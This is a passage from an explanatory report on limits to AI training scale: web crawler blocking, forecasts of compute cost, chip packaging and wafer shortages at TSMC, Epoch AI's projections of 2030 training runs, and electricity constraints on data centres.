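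| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, September 2025 | Top thousand | GPTBot 25.2% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, September 2025 | 3,668 news outlets | GPTBot 34.2% |
| AnswerIndex, November 2026 | Top 10,000 | GPTBot 16.8%, CCBot 17.8% |
| IPTC, 2026 | Sites the IPTC crawls | CCBot 41.3% |

The samples differ too much to show a trend. AnswerIndex first published a figure of 25.2% for GPTBot, then corrected it to 16.8% after excluding 715 sites that had refused to serve their robots.txt file. Some of those sites may well block AI crawlers' connections too, instead of using robots.txt to ask them to stay away.

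Blocking of that kind is spreading. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported in 2025 that the share of its sites GPTBot visited had fallen from 35% to 29% in a year as more customers blocked it. In 2026 Cloudflare began to block training crawlers by default on pages that show advertisements, according to *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*. By June, Reuters and Time were admitting only approved crawlers, Southern (2026) reported in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*. In November, Deck (2026) reported that another large newspaper was blocking bots, in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*. But news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to research from Rutgers and Wharton cited by PPC Land.

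Restrictions on crawling change the projected exhaustion date very little. Losing 7% of the usable text would bring it forward by about a month, and losing a third would bring it forward by five or six months. The effect on quality could be greater, because the sites that restrict crawling are often the better ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of news outlets rated highly for factual accuracy blocked GPTBot, compared with 4% of those with a low rating. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a large collection of web text, the share of tokens from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. However, the proportion of educational text was somewhat higher after 2022 than before.

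A robots.txt file also affects only future crawls. More than a fifth of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, came from pages that sites had barred Common Crawl from by August 2025, but the text is still in the collection. In June 2026 a group of American news publishers told Common Crawl to stop collecting their pages and delete the copies it already had, Tobitt (2026) reported in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*.

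## Forecasts that chip cost and chip supply would end compute growth

Before anyone worried about running out of text, researchers expected the cost of computing to stop training runs from growing. The debate began in May 2018, when OpenAI's *AI and compute* showed that the compute of the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. The trend ran from AlexNet, an image recognition model trained on two graphics chips in under a week, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go with 300,000 times as much compute. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

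Most of the growth came from researchers paying to use more chips at once. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit this growth, but thought it could continue for several more years. The largest training runs used hardware worth less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

### Carey's estimate

Two months later, in a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out how soon the trend would become unaffordable. Compute was growing tenfold a year, and the price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget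 of Amazon or Google. The time left was

log₁₀($20 billion/$10 million) × 1.13 to 1.39 years ≈ 3.7 to 4.6 years,

which gives a date between spring 2022 and early 2023. A government willing to spend 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion, could keep going for 5 to 6 years. Specialized chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add another 3 or 4. Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most, and stressed that it might end sooner. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had just told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected five more years of it with existing hardware technology. Carey called this a bold prediction.

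### The CSET calculation

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, January 2022) is the best-known forecast of this kind. Published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, it named three limits: the cost of training, the supply of chips and the difficulty of making many chips work together.

The cost estimate used the rental price of Google's TPU v3 chip. One petaflop/s-day (10^15 operations a second for a day) took 57 hours on the chip and cost about $450. On the 3.4-month doubling trend, the largest run at the end of 2021 would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days and cost more than $450 million. The estimate then extended the trend and compared the projected costs with those of famous projects.

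| What one training run would cost as much as | Approximate cost | Date on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo program, at the same share of GDP today | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| The whole US economy for a year | US GDP | June 2026 |

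Lohn and Musser thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as had been spent on finding the Higgs boson. They expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not already. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the date when the projected cost of one model reached US GDP would move back only to November 2026, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

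Lohn and Musser estimated from the 123 million graphics chips shipped in one quarter of 2021 that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, and they assumed that each chip lasts three years. On those figures, by December 2025 a single model on the trend would need every AI chip in every data centre to run continuously for three years. The estimate of 35 million was far too high. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, a boom year. Lohn and Musser knew that they were probably overcounting, because they had inferred the number of chips from revenue and data-centre chips cost more than gaming chips. But at the trend's growth rate, even a tenfold error in the supply moves the date by only a year.

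CSET gave no date for the engineering limit. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, and one copy of Megatron-Turing, a 530-billion-parameter model from 2021, needed 280. Chips working on the same model have to keep exchanging results, which causes congestion at large scale. CSET described managing this traffic as arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and said some experts doubted that developers could split the work across many more chips.

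### What happened to the trend

The 3.4-month doubling had ended before CSET wrote about it, and probably before Carey did. Training AlphaGo Zero in 2017 took about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, and training GPT-3 in 2020 took 3,640, less than twice as much. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found less than one doubling from 2018 to 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Lohn and Musser had suspected a slowdown because GPT-3 was well below the 20,000 petaflop/s-days predicted by the trend.

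A shortage of money or chips doesn't explain the pause. Even by the higher of Lohn and Musser's estimates, GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train, less than 1/4,000 of Carey's ceiling for a private company. OpenAI had said that growth would continue if there was enough economic incentive, and there may not have been enough before language models could do much that people would pay for.

Growth then resumed at a slower rate. Epoch AI estimates it at about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with an interval of four to six, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold a year for the most notable models since 2010. The largest run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, which implies 4.2-fold growth a year. If the old trend had continued, the largest run of mid-2025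 would have been about a thousand times bigger than Grok 4.

The engineering limit turned out to be the least serious of the three. By 2025 the largest AI supercomputers had more than 100,000 chips, over twenty times as many as Megatron-Turing's developers used. Cost was not prohibitive either. At CSET's 2021 prices, Grok 4's compute would have cost about $2.6 billion, less than the National Ignition Facility, and newer chips provide more compute per dollar.

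Brockman's forecast was wrong. Carey's holds up because it was only an upper bound, but the spending limits played no part in ending the trend. Lohn and Musser were right that the doubling rate could not last and that compute growth would "probably slow rather than end abruptly". They also wrote that AI progress would not stop. Growth slowed to fourfold a year, which is still fast. Lohn and Musser wrongly expected companies to put less effort into ever larger general models and more into adapting existing ones, and they advised governments to invest in researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing power.

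The calculation could not have shown how much growth would slow. When demand grows 11.5-fold a year, it soon reaches any limit, so a forecaster can be nearly certain that the trend will end without knowing which limit will end it or how fast growth will be afterward. With slower growth, the same method gives a much later date. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning* set a ceiling of 1% of US GDP, nearly the same as Carey's ceiling for a government, but assumed that costs rise about threefold a year. In the simplest version of that forecast, costs reach the ceiling in 2032, with an interval from 2031 to 2036.

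Spending limits are also hard to guess. Carey's $20 billion limit seemed generous for a private company in 2018. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, founded in 2021, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. That figure covers all of the company's research and the running of its models for customers, not just one training run. But a company spending at that rate could pay for an experiment that Carey thought only the richest firms could afford.

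### How an AI chip is made

From 2023, developers had the money to buy more chips than the industry could make. The shortage affected only part of the chip supply chain, for reasons that depend on how a chip is assembled.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes three main inputs to AI chips. The first is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, printing many at a time on round silicon wafers. The second is high-bandwidth memory, made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The third is advanced packaging, which joins the other two. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places the logic die and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

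TSMC makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it with memory about 8 weeks before shipping. If memory or packaging capacity is unavailable, the die has to wait.

Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and more than 90% of its high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into phones, personal computers and network equipment.

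To double their output with the same technology, the four designers would have needed about 24% of the logic supply, which they could get by outbidding phone makers. They would also have needed more than 180% of the packaging supply. They could not have bought that much at any price until TSMC built new packaging lines, because there were hardly any other customers to outbid. Packaging therefore limited the output of AI chips while wafers did not, even though TSMC's advanced wafer factories were busy too.

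The percentages are estimates, because chip designers do not publish how many chips they sell and TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity. Epoch AI inferred chip sales from revenue and assumed prices. But the gap between 12% and 90% is too wide to be explained by errors in these estimates.

### When packaging would catch up

In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that TSMC could meet only about 80% of demand for CoWoS packaging and that the shortage should ease around early 2025. A month earlier, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had told investors that supply would increase every quarter through 2024. By July 2024 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected packaging supply to stay tight through 2025 and hoped for relief in 2026.

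TSMC did build the capacity. Epoch AI relies on estimates from the research firm TrendForce and the industry site SemiWiki, which together give these ranges:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year, at the midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | 1.9-fold |

Liu's date was close to right in one sense. Epoch AI found that packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but that it eased during 2025 and memory became the main bottleneck. By the end of 2025, the four designers' share of CoWoS had fallen to roughly 80–85%.

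Packaging remained scarce, however. In October 2025 TSMC's managers still described both wafer and packaging capacity as very tight, according to VectorShift's summary of their call with investors. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported that CoWoS was still in short supply in September 2026. TSMC had increased capacity almost fivefold in two years, but demand still exceeded it. If the forecasts meant that TSMC would soon be able to fill every order, they were wrong in both 2025 and 2026.

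### How fast sales of computing power have grown

AI chip sales kept growing quickly throughout the shortage. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that growth had slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling about every nine months. Its earlier estimate, in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* (January 2026), was 3.3-fold a year, but that covered growth since 2022 and so included the 2023 surge.

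Packaging capacity, which grew about 2.2-fold a year over 2024 and 2025, probably does not explain the whole slowdown. 2023 was an unusual year, because companies were reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4 and Nvidia had a new chip, the H100, to sell them. Sixfold growth from such a low base would probably not have lasted even with unlimited packaging. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

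The largest training runs have grown faster than chip sales, which is possible as long as a few companies take a growing share of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If their share was a quarter and their use grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, as it did in the latest year, they would be using all of it after

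log(4)/log(4/2.6) ≈ 3.2 years.

Google, Meta and everyone else will not give up their chips, so the three companies' growth would have to slow towards the industry's overall pace before then.

### Scarce wafers in 2026

AI chip designers could get more logic dies by outbidding other customers only while their share of supply was small. A 12% share that doubled every year would reach 100% in about three years. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected advanced wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, partly because Nvidia's Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which is newer than the processes used for most earlier AI chips.

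TSMC was already describing a shortage on its January 2026 earnings call (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Wei said the company was converting older 5nm production lines to 3nm and opening new factories earlier than planned. According to StatementDog's Chinese summary of the call, when managers were asked whether electricity would hold AI back, they answered that cloud companies had planned their power supply years ahead and that the main bottleneck was TSMC's own wafer supply.

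By June, TSMC had raised 3nm output to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month and still could not meet demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). Wang (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, quotes Wei as saying "We are trying not to become the bottleneck". TechNode expected a 15% price rise in the second half of the year, but Wei had just told shareholders that prices would stay stable, according to Morales (2026), in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*. If TSMC charges less than its customers would pay, the shortage will mostly affect waiting times and who gets the wafers.

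TSMC's revenue gives some idea of who got the new capacity. Chips for high-performance computing, a category that includes AI, brought in 58% of revenue in 2025 and 68% in the third quarter of 2026. The share from phone chips fell from 29% to 21%, but total revenue grew so much that phone chips still earned slightly more in that quarter than in an average quarter of 2025. So far AI chip designers seem to have taken most of the new capacity without taking much from phone makers, though higher prices could hide a fall in the number of phone wafers.

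In October TSMC raised its forecast of sales growth for 2026 to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). In January it had expected close to 30%. Asian chip companies' share prices were falling at the time, as investors worried about calls to slow AI development and about how customers would pay for their data centres. TSMC replied that demand exceeded supply even after it had allowed for its customers' finances and electricity, and that it had sent a team to the United States to check on power and construction, according to Park (2026), in a Korean report on TSMC's call for iNews24. TSMC has an interest in saying this, and customers who expect a shortage sometimes order more than they need. Still, the company has acted on its view by raising its planned investment for 2026 from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion,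 after spending $40.9 billion in 2025.

Accounts of the October call differ on the outlook. Park reports that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Zheng (2026), in a Chinese report for Yicai, writes that Wei said the gap is still large and that he cannot tell whether it will widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their orders.

A wafer shortage will probably take longer to fix than the packaging shortage did. TSMC's total wafer capacity has historically grown by only about 4% to 9% a year, Park reports, and the supply of chipmaking equipment is also tight. TSMC expects to double its output of 2nm chips in 2027 and is adding another 3nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan. That factory is due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, according to Zhang's Chinese report on the call for Wallstreetcn.

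## The 2024 forecast that scaling could continue to 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined four limits on scaling together, whereas most forecasts of a shortage follow one input until it runs out. The compute used in the largest training runs had reached about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and had been growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would lead to 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size would likely be feasible by 2030. Its compute would exceed GPT-4's by as large a factor as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, a 2019 model with only rudimentary writing ability.

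They did not predict that anyone would pay for such a run, which would need chips costing hundreds of billions of dollars. For each limit, they estimated the supply in 2030, the share one company could devote to a single run, and the training compute this share would allow. They assumed runs would last two to nine months. The ranges in the table are 80% intervals. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

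| Limit | Available for one run in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | up to nine months of running time | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

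The researchers expected power to limit scaling first, followed by chips. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is near the top of the range for a single site, so a developer would probably have to spread it over several.

### The power one run would need

Epoch AI started from the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained for 72 days on 16,000 H100s. Each chip draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network almost double that, and cooling and power distribution add another 20%, for a total of about 1,700 watts per chip. The run therefore needed about 27 megawatts.

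A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP takes about 5,000 times as much compute, but three changes reduce the power it needs:

- If efficiency keeps improving 1.28-fold a year, chips in 2030 will do about four times as much work per watt.
- Calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which are more precise, doubles the work per watt again.
- If run length keeps growing 20% a year, runs will last about three times as long.

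Together these reduce the power 24-fold, so the run needs

27 MW × 5,000/24 ≈ 5,600 MW,

or about 6 GW. All US data centres together were drawing an average of about 20 GW at the time. The third change saves no energy, because a longer run only spreads the same consumption over more days. If the 2030 run also had to finish in 72 days, it would need about 17 GW.

### The power one company could get

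To estimate the supply, the researchers began with about 40 GW of data-centre capacity in the United States. Growth of 15% a year would raise this to about 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the largest share might control a third of that and use 80% of its share for one training run, which gives about 8 GW.

This result is very sensitive to the growth rate, because the 30 GW is the difference between two larger numbers. If total capacity grew 10% a year, only about 12 GW would remain for AI and 3 GW for the largest run. At 20% a year, the run would get 16 GW. Epoch AI conservatively assumed that supply would not grow faster than utilities and analysts expected. Cost alone would not rule out faster growth, since building and running new gas plants would add only about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030. It was less certain that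 anyone could connect new plants to the grid in time.

Sites that share a training run have to exchange their results, so they also need a fast connection. With one network switch of the kind available in 2024, each exchange for a 16-trillion-parameter model would take about five seconds, limiting the run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP, but data centres can use many switches side by side. Epoch AI expected connections of 4 to 20 petabits (10^15 bits) per second by 2030, enough for a run of at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres.

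### Chips and data

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 16 million H100-equivalents running for six months at 40% of their peak speed. In the median projection, one company could use 100 million, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The researchers assumed that the number of AI chips made each year would grow by 30% to 100% annually, limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and that new chips would become 44% faster every year. They did not expect TSMC's wafer supply to be the main limit, because H100s used about 5% of its capacity for 5-nanometre chips.

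Data was the most uncertain of the four constraints. Under compute-optimal training, all the text on the indexed web would support a run of only about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, so the forecast relied on images and video to supply the rest. Compute rises with the square of the number of tokens, so a fiftyfold range in data becomes a more than thousandfold range in compute. The researchers left out synthetic data to be cautious. They speculated that a developer could generate enough good text for a frontier run by roughly doubling the run's total compute.

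### The latency limit

More chips can speed up training only to a point, because the software must process batches of training data one at a time. It adjusts the model's parameters after each batch, and the next batch uses the adjusted parameters.

There is another sequence within each batch. A language model consists of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. The data passes forward through every layer, and then the calculation of the adjustments passes back through all of them. However many chips a developer has, training therefore takes at least

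T = t × L × D/B

Here t is the shortest time a batch can spend on one layer, L is the number of layers, D is the number of training tokens, and B is the number of tokens in a batch. D/B is the number of adjustments, which have to happen one after another.

Each layer requires four large multiplications in a row in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. On Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, even a tiny multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds from start to finish. Eight chips in the same server then need about 9.2 microseconds to combine their results, which brings the total to 13.7 microseconds per multiplication. The eight multiplications therefore take about 110 microseconds per layer, and Epoch AI used 120 for its estimate.

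Epoch AI also assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the size outsiders believe OpenAI used for GPT-4. A compute-optimal model with 700 trillion parameters would need 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 233 million batches. To finish in nine months, a developer could spend only a tenth of a second on each batch, enough time for about 850 layers. Larger models usually have more layers, and Epoch AI assumed that the number grows with the cube root of the parameter count. On that assumption, the largest model a developer could train in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters and require about 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

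That calculation sets the limit too high, because a model of that size would not fit in one server. In a more realistic example, 16 groups of chips have to combine their results after every multiplication. Each combination takes about 50 microseconds, or 400 microseconds per layer, which lowers the limit to 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

Developers could raise the limit by using larger batches, so that training takes fewer adjustments. But beyond a certain batch size, extra text hardly improves each adjustment. Researchers don't know how quickly that size grows as models get larger. Epoch AI's range of 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP assumes this size grows with the cube root of the parameter count. Even the lower end is 15 times the projected run for 2030, or about two more years of fourfold annual growth. Models with fewer layers, or chips with more direct connections, could raise the limit further.

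The distance between sites causes little delay. A signal would take about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre linking the main US data-centre regions, and each adjustment to the model would need two trips. A 300-day training run would have time for about 240 million adjustments, enough to reach 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

A year later, Epoch AI studied power again with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for the electricity industry. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) put the largest runs of the time at 100 to 150 megawatts. To project their growth, the researchers divided the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency and run length. Compute was growing 4.2-fold a year. They expected efficiency to improve by 33% to 52% a year and runs to become 10% to 20% longer:

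4.2/(1.52 × 1.20) ≈ 2.3 and 4.2/(1.33 × 1.10) ≈ 2.9.

The power needed for the largest run would therefore grow 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year, slightly faster than the historical 2.2-fold. Epoch AI's summary of the study put this demand at 4 to 16 GW in 2030. The researchers did not model supply in detail and were not certain that so much power growth was feasible.

The main change from 2024 was the assumption about run length. Many runs already lasted more than 100 days, and a developer who trains for too long risks falling behind rivals who start later with better methods. If run length grows 10% a year instead of 20%, the power required in the 2024 example rises from 6 GW to about 10 GW. Longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI warned that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stopped getting longer, unless developers used more chips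 to compensate.

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, projected a training run of about 10^29 FLOP in 2030, half the size forecast in 2024. The run would need about 10 GW of power and roughly $200 billion of hardware. The study also projected 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time, which is inconsistent with its FLOP figure, because 10^29 FLOP is only about 200 times the compute of Grok 4. It found no single obstacle that would clearly stop scaling before 2030 and identified investment as the biggest uncertainty.

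By May 2026, Epoch AI expected chip production to limit growth within a few years, because OpenAI and Anthropic could keep quadrupling their compute each year only by using a growing share of the world's chips. If the world's total compute keeps growing at its latest rate, they can do this for a little over three years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumed that the total would triple every year, which gives about five years.

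After that, the whole industry's computing power would have to grow fourfold a year to keep the trend going. Chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Spending that started at $1 trillion in 2027 would reach about $19 trillion by 2030, nearly a fifth of the world's current output. Epoch AI thought this possible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. It still did not expect progress to stop, because companies could keep adding chips without raising their spending, and the chips would keep improving.

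The 2026 analysis is mostly about what happens once the leading companies can no longer increase their share. If the five-year estimate is right, they could keep quadrupling their compute until about 2030, so the 2024 forecast could still come true. Growth would slow before then if the three-year estimate is right.

### How the forecast stood in December 2026

The forecast is for 2030, but the trend behind it also implies how much compute training runs should use in earlier years. Fourfold growth a year from 5 × 10^25 FLOP in August 2024 gives about 1.8 × 10^26 by July 2025 and 1.3 × 10^27 by December 2026. EPRI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. Both were well above the trend.

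If Grok 4 were still the largest run in December 2026, growth would have stopped for 17 months. But outsiders suspect that companies have trained larger models without disclosing it. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos and another 2026 model, known as Spud. It assumes that a company used 300 megawatts of chips for three months at 40% of their peak speed, which gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is almost exactly on the trend, but the estimate is based on what a plausible set of chips could do, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

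Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold growth a year does not establish whether training runs are still growing either, because it covers the whole period since 2020 and its researchers have little data on closed models after early 2025. For some models, Epoch AI has had to infer training compute from benchmark scores. Better training methods can also raise those scores, so the inferred figures are not independent evidence of whether runs are still growing.

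According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total computing capacity over time. That capacity, measured in power, tripled during 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 GW, and roughly tripled again during 2025, to 1.9 GW. These totals do not show the size of any one training run, because OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments in 2024 and about half of all its compute to serve customers in 2025.

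The evidence on sites and chips is much better, and most of it supports the forecast. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. Cooling would bring the total to about 1.2 GW. One site has already reached the low end of the 1 to 5 GW range for 2030. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 GW for hardware in 2028. These estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

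Epoch AI found that computing power at the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026, the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Under the 2024 study's assumptions, a six-month training run using the whole site would take about 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4. That is within the range Epoch AI forecast for a single site in 2030. In practice, the site has several users, including Anthropic.

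Chip supply has also grown about as expected. The 2024 assumptions about the number and speed of chips imply that the computing power sold each year would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold. The actual rate since 2024 has been 2.5-fold. The forecast was less accurate about which part of the supply chain would become scarce, since TSMC was short of advanced wafers by 2026.

### Objections to the forecast

Companies may be able to do a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP and still have better uses for the chips. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the growth of earlier GPT models, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had been disappointed that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.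 Grok 4 was not much better than smaller models either, though some people blamed xAI's training methods.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributed the drop in compute to post-training. OpenAI could get more from post-training a smaller model, and it did not have time to scale up the post-training. Epoch AI expected the company to return to larger runs once it had learned how to use more compute in post-training. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, but outsiders cannot check this prediction without knowing how much compute OpenAI used to train them.

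In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But training runs take only part of this money, so total spending could keep growing even if the largest runs did not. The 2024 study's argument for spending far more was that AI able to replace human workers could earn part of the $60 trillion the world pays them each year. Investors would need to be fairly confident of this before the largest runs had shown it was possible.

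Large projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that every tenfold increase in a company's total computing power adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it. This would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Training runs could keep growing at the old rate for a while if they took a larger share of the company's computing power.

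Some earlier doubts about power now look too pessimistic. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumed that GPT-5 would need about 250 megawatts and GPT-6 about 2.5 GW, and argued that developers would struggle to build on that scale. GPT-5 was smaller than the trend implied, but by late 2026 several sites had three or four times the 250 megawatts that the post had assumed for GPT-5.

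Other forecasts put the slowdown later in the decade. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP for 2028, in line with the trend of fourfold growth a year, but also projects that the model will have less than a quarter of the data it could use. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so that gains which used to take a year will take three or four. Compute would then grow about 1.5-fold a year. If the slowdown began at the end of 2028, the largest run at the end of 2030 would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a quarter of what Epoch AI considered feasible.

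## Forecasts that the electricity grid would limit AI data centres

Epoch AI's 2024 study ranked electricity as the most likely limit on the largest training runs, ahead of chips and data. People in the industry had been warning of a power shortage since early that year. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, told a conference that electricity would run short next, after chips. He expected that by the following year companies would not find "enough electricity to run all the chips", New Atlas reported. In March, *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) argued that a lack of data-centre space was already limiting AI more than a lack of chips, because the chips for a training run generally have to sit close together.

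In April 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies would run into energy limits before further investment stopped being worthwhile. A big data centre at the time drew about 150 megawatts. Nobody had built a one-gigawatt data centre, and Zuckerberg thought that somebody would, but "it's not going to be next year". No AI site reached a gigawatt in 2025 and several did in 2026, so he was right about both the construction and the timing.

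Musk's date was wrong, as computing capacity at the largest AI site more than quadrupled between September 2024 and December 2025. In January 2026 he repeated the forecast, saying that the industry would be making more chips than it could turn on "maybe even later this year" (Fortune, 2026). He had some evidence for this. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in, and Fortune reported that two large data centres in Santa Clara, California, might stand empty for years waiting for power.

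### Energy, capacity and connection

A data centre can lack electricity in three ways. Power plants may generate too little energy over the year. They may generate enough in total but too little at the hours of highest demand, such as hot summer evenings. Or there may be enough power at every hour, but no line or substation to bring it to the site.

Forecasters measure the first in terawatt-hours (TWh, a trillion watt-hours) and the other two in gigawatts, and converting between them is surprisingly uncertain. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, project that US data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030. Spread evenly over the 8,760 hours of the year, that is 74 GW. But operators ask the grid for more than they use on average, to allow for backup equipment, maintenance and safety margins. The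 researchers estimate that data centres use only about half of the capacity they request, which gives

74 GW/0.5 = 148 GW.

If operators used 80% of capacity, they would need only 93 GW for the same energy. Smith and colleagues say that current utilization is not well documented.

Electricity shortages at peak hours cause blackouts, and American grid operators usually plan for a shortfall on no more than one day in ten years. PJM runs the grid in 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, including Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Consultants working for Pennsylvania's utility regulator modelled what would happen on PJM's grid if data centres kept growing. In their worst case, PJM would have shortfalls on more than 13 days a year by 2030, over 100 times as many as it plans for (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth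 continues*). On those days, some customers would lose power for some hours, but the whole region would not.

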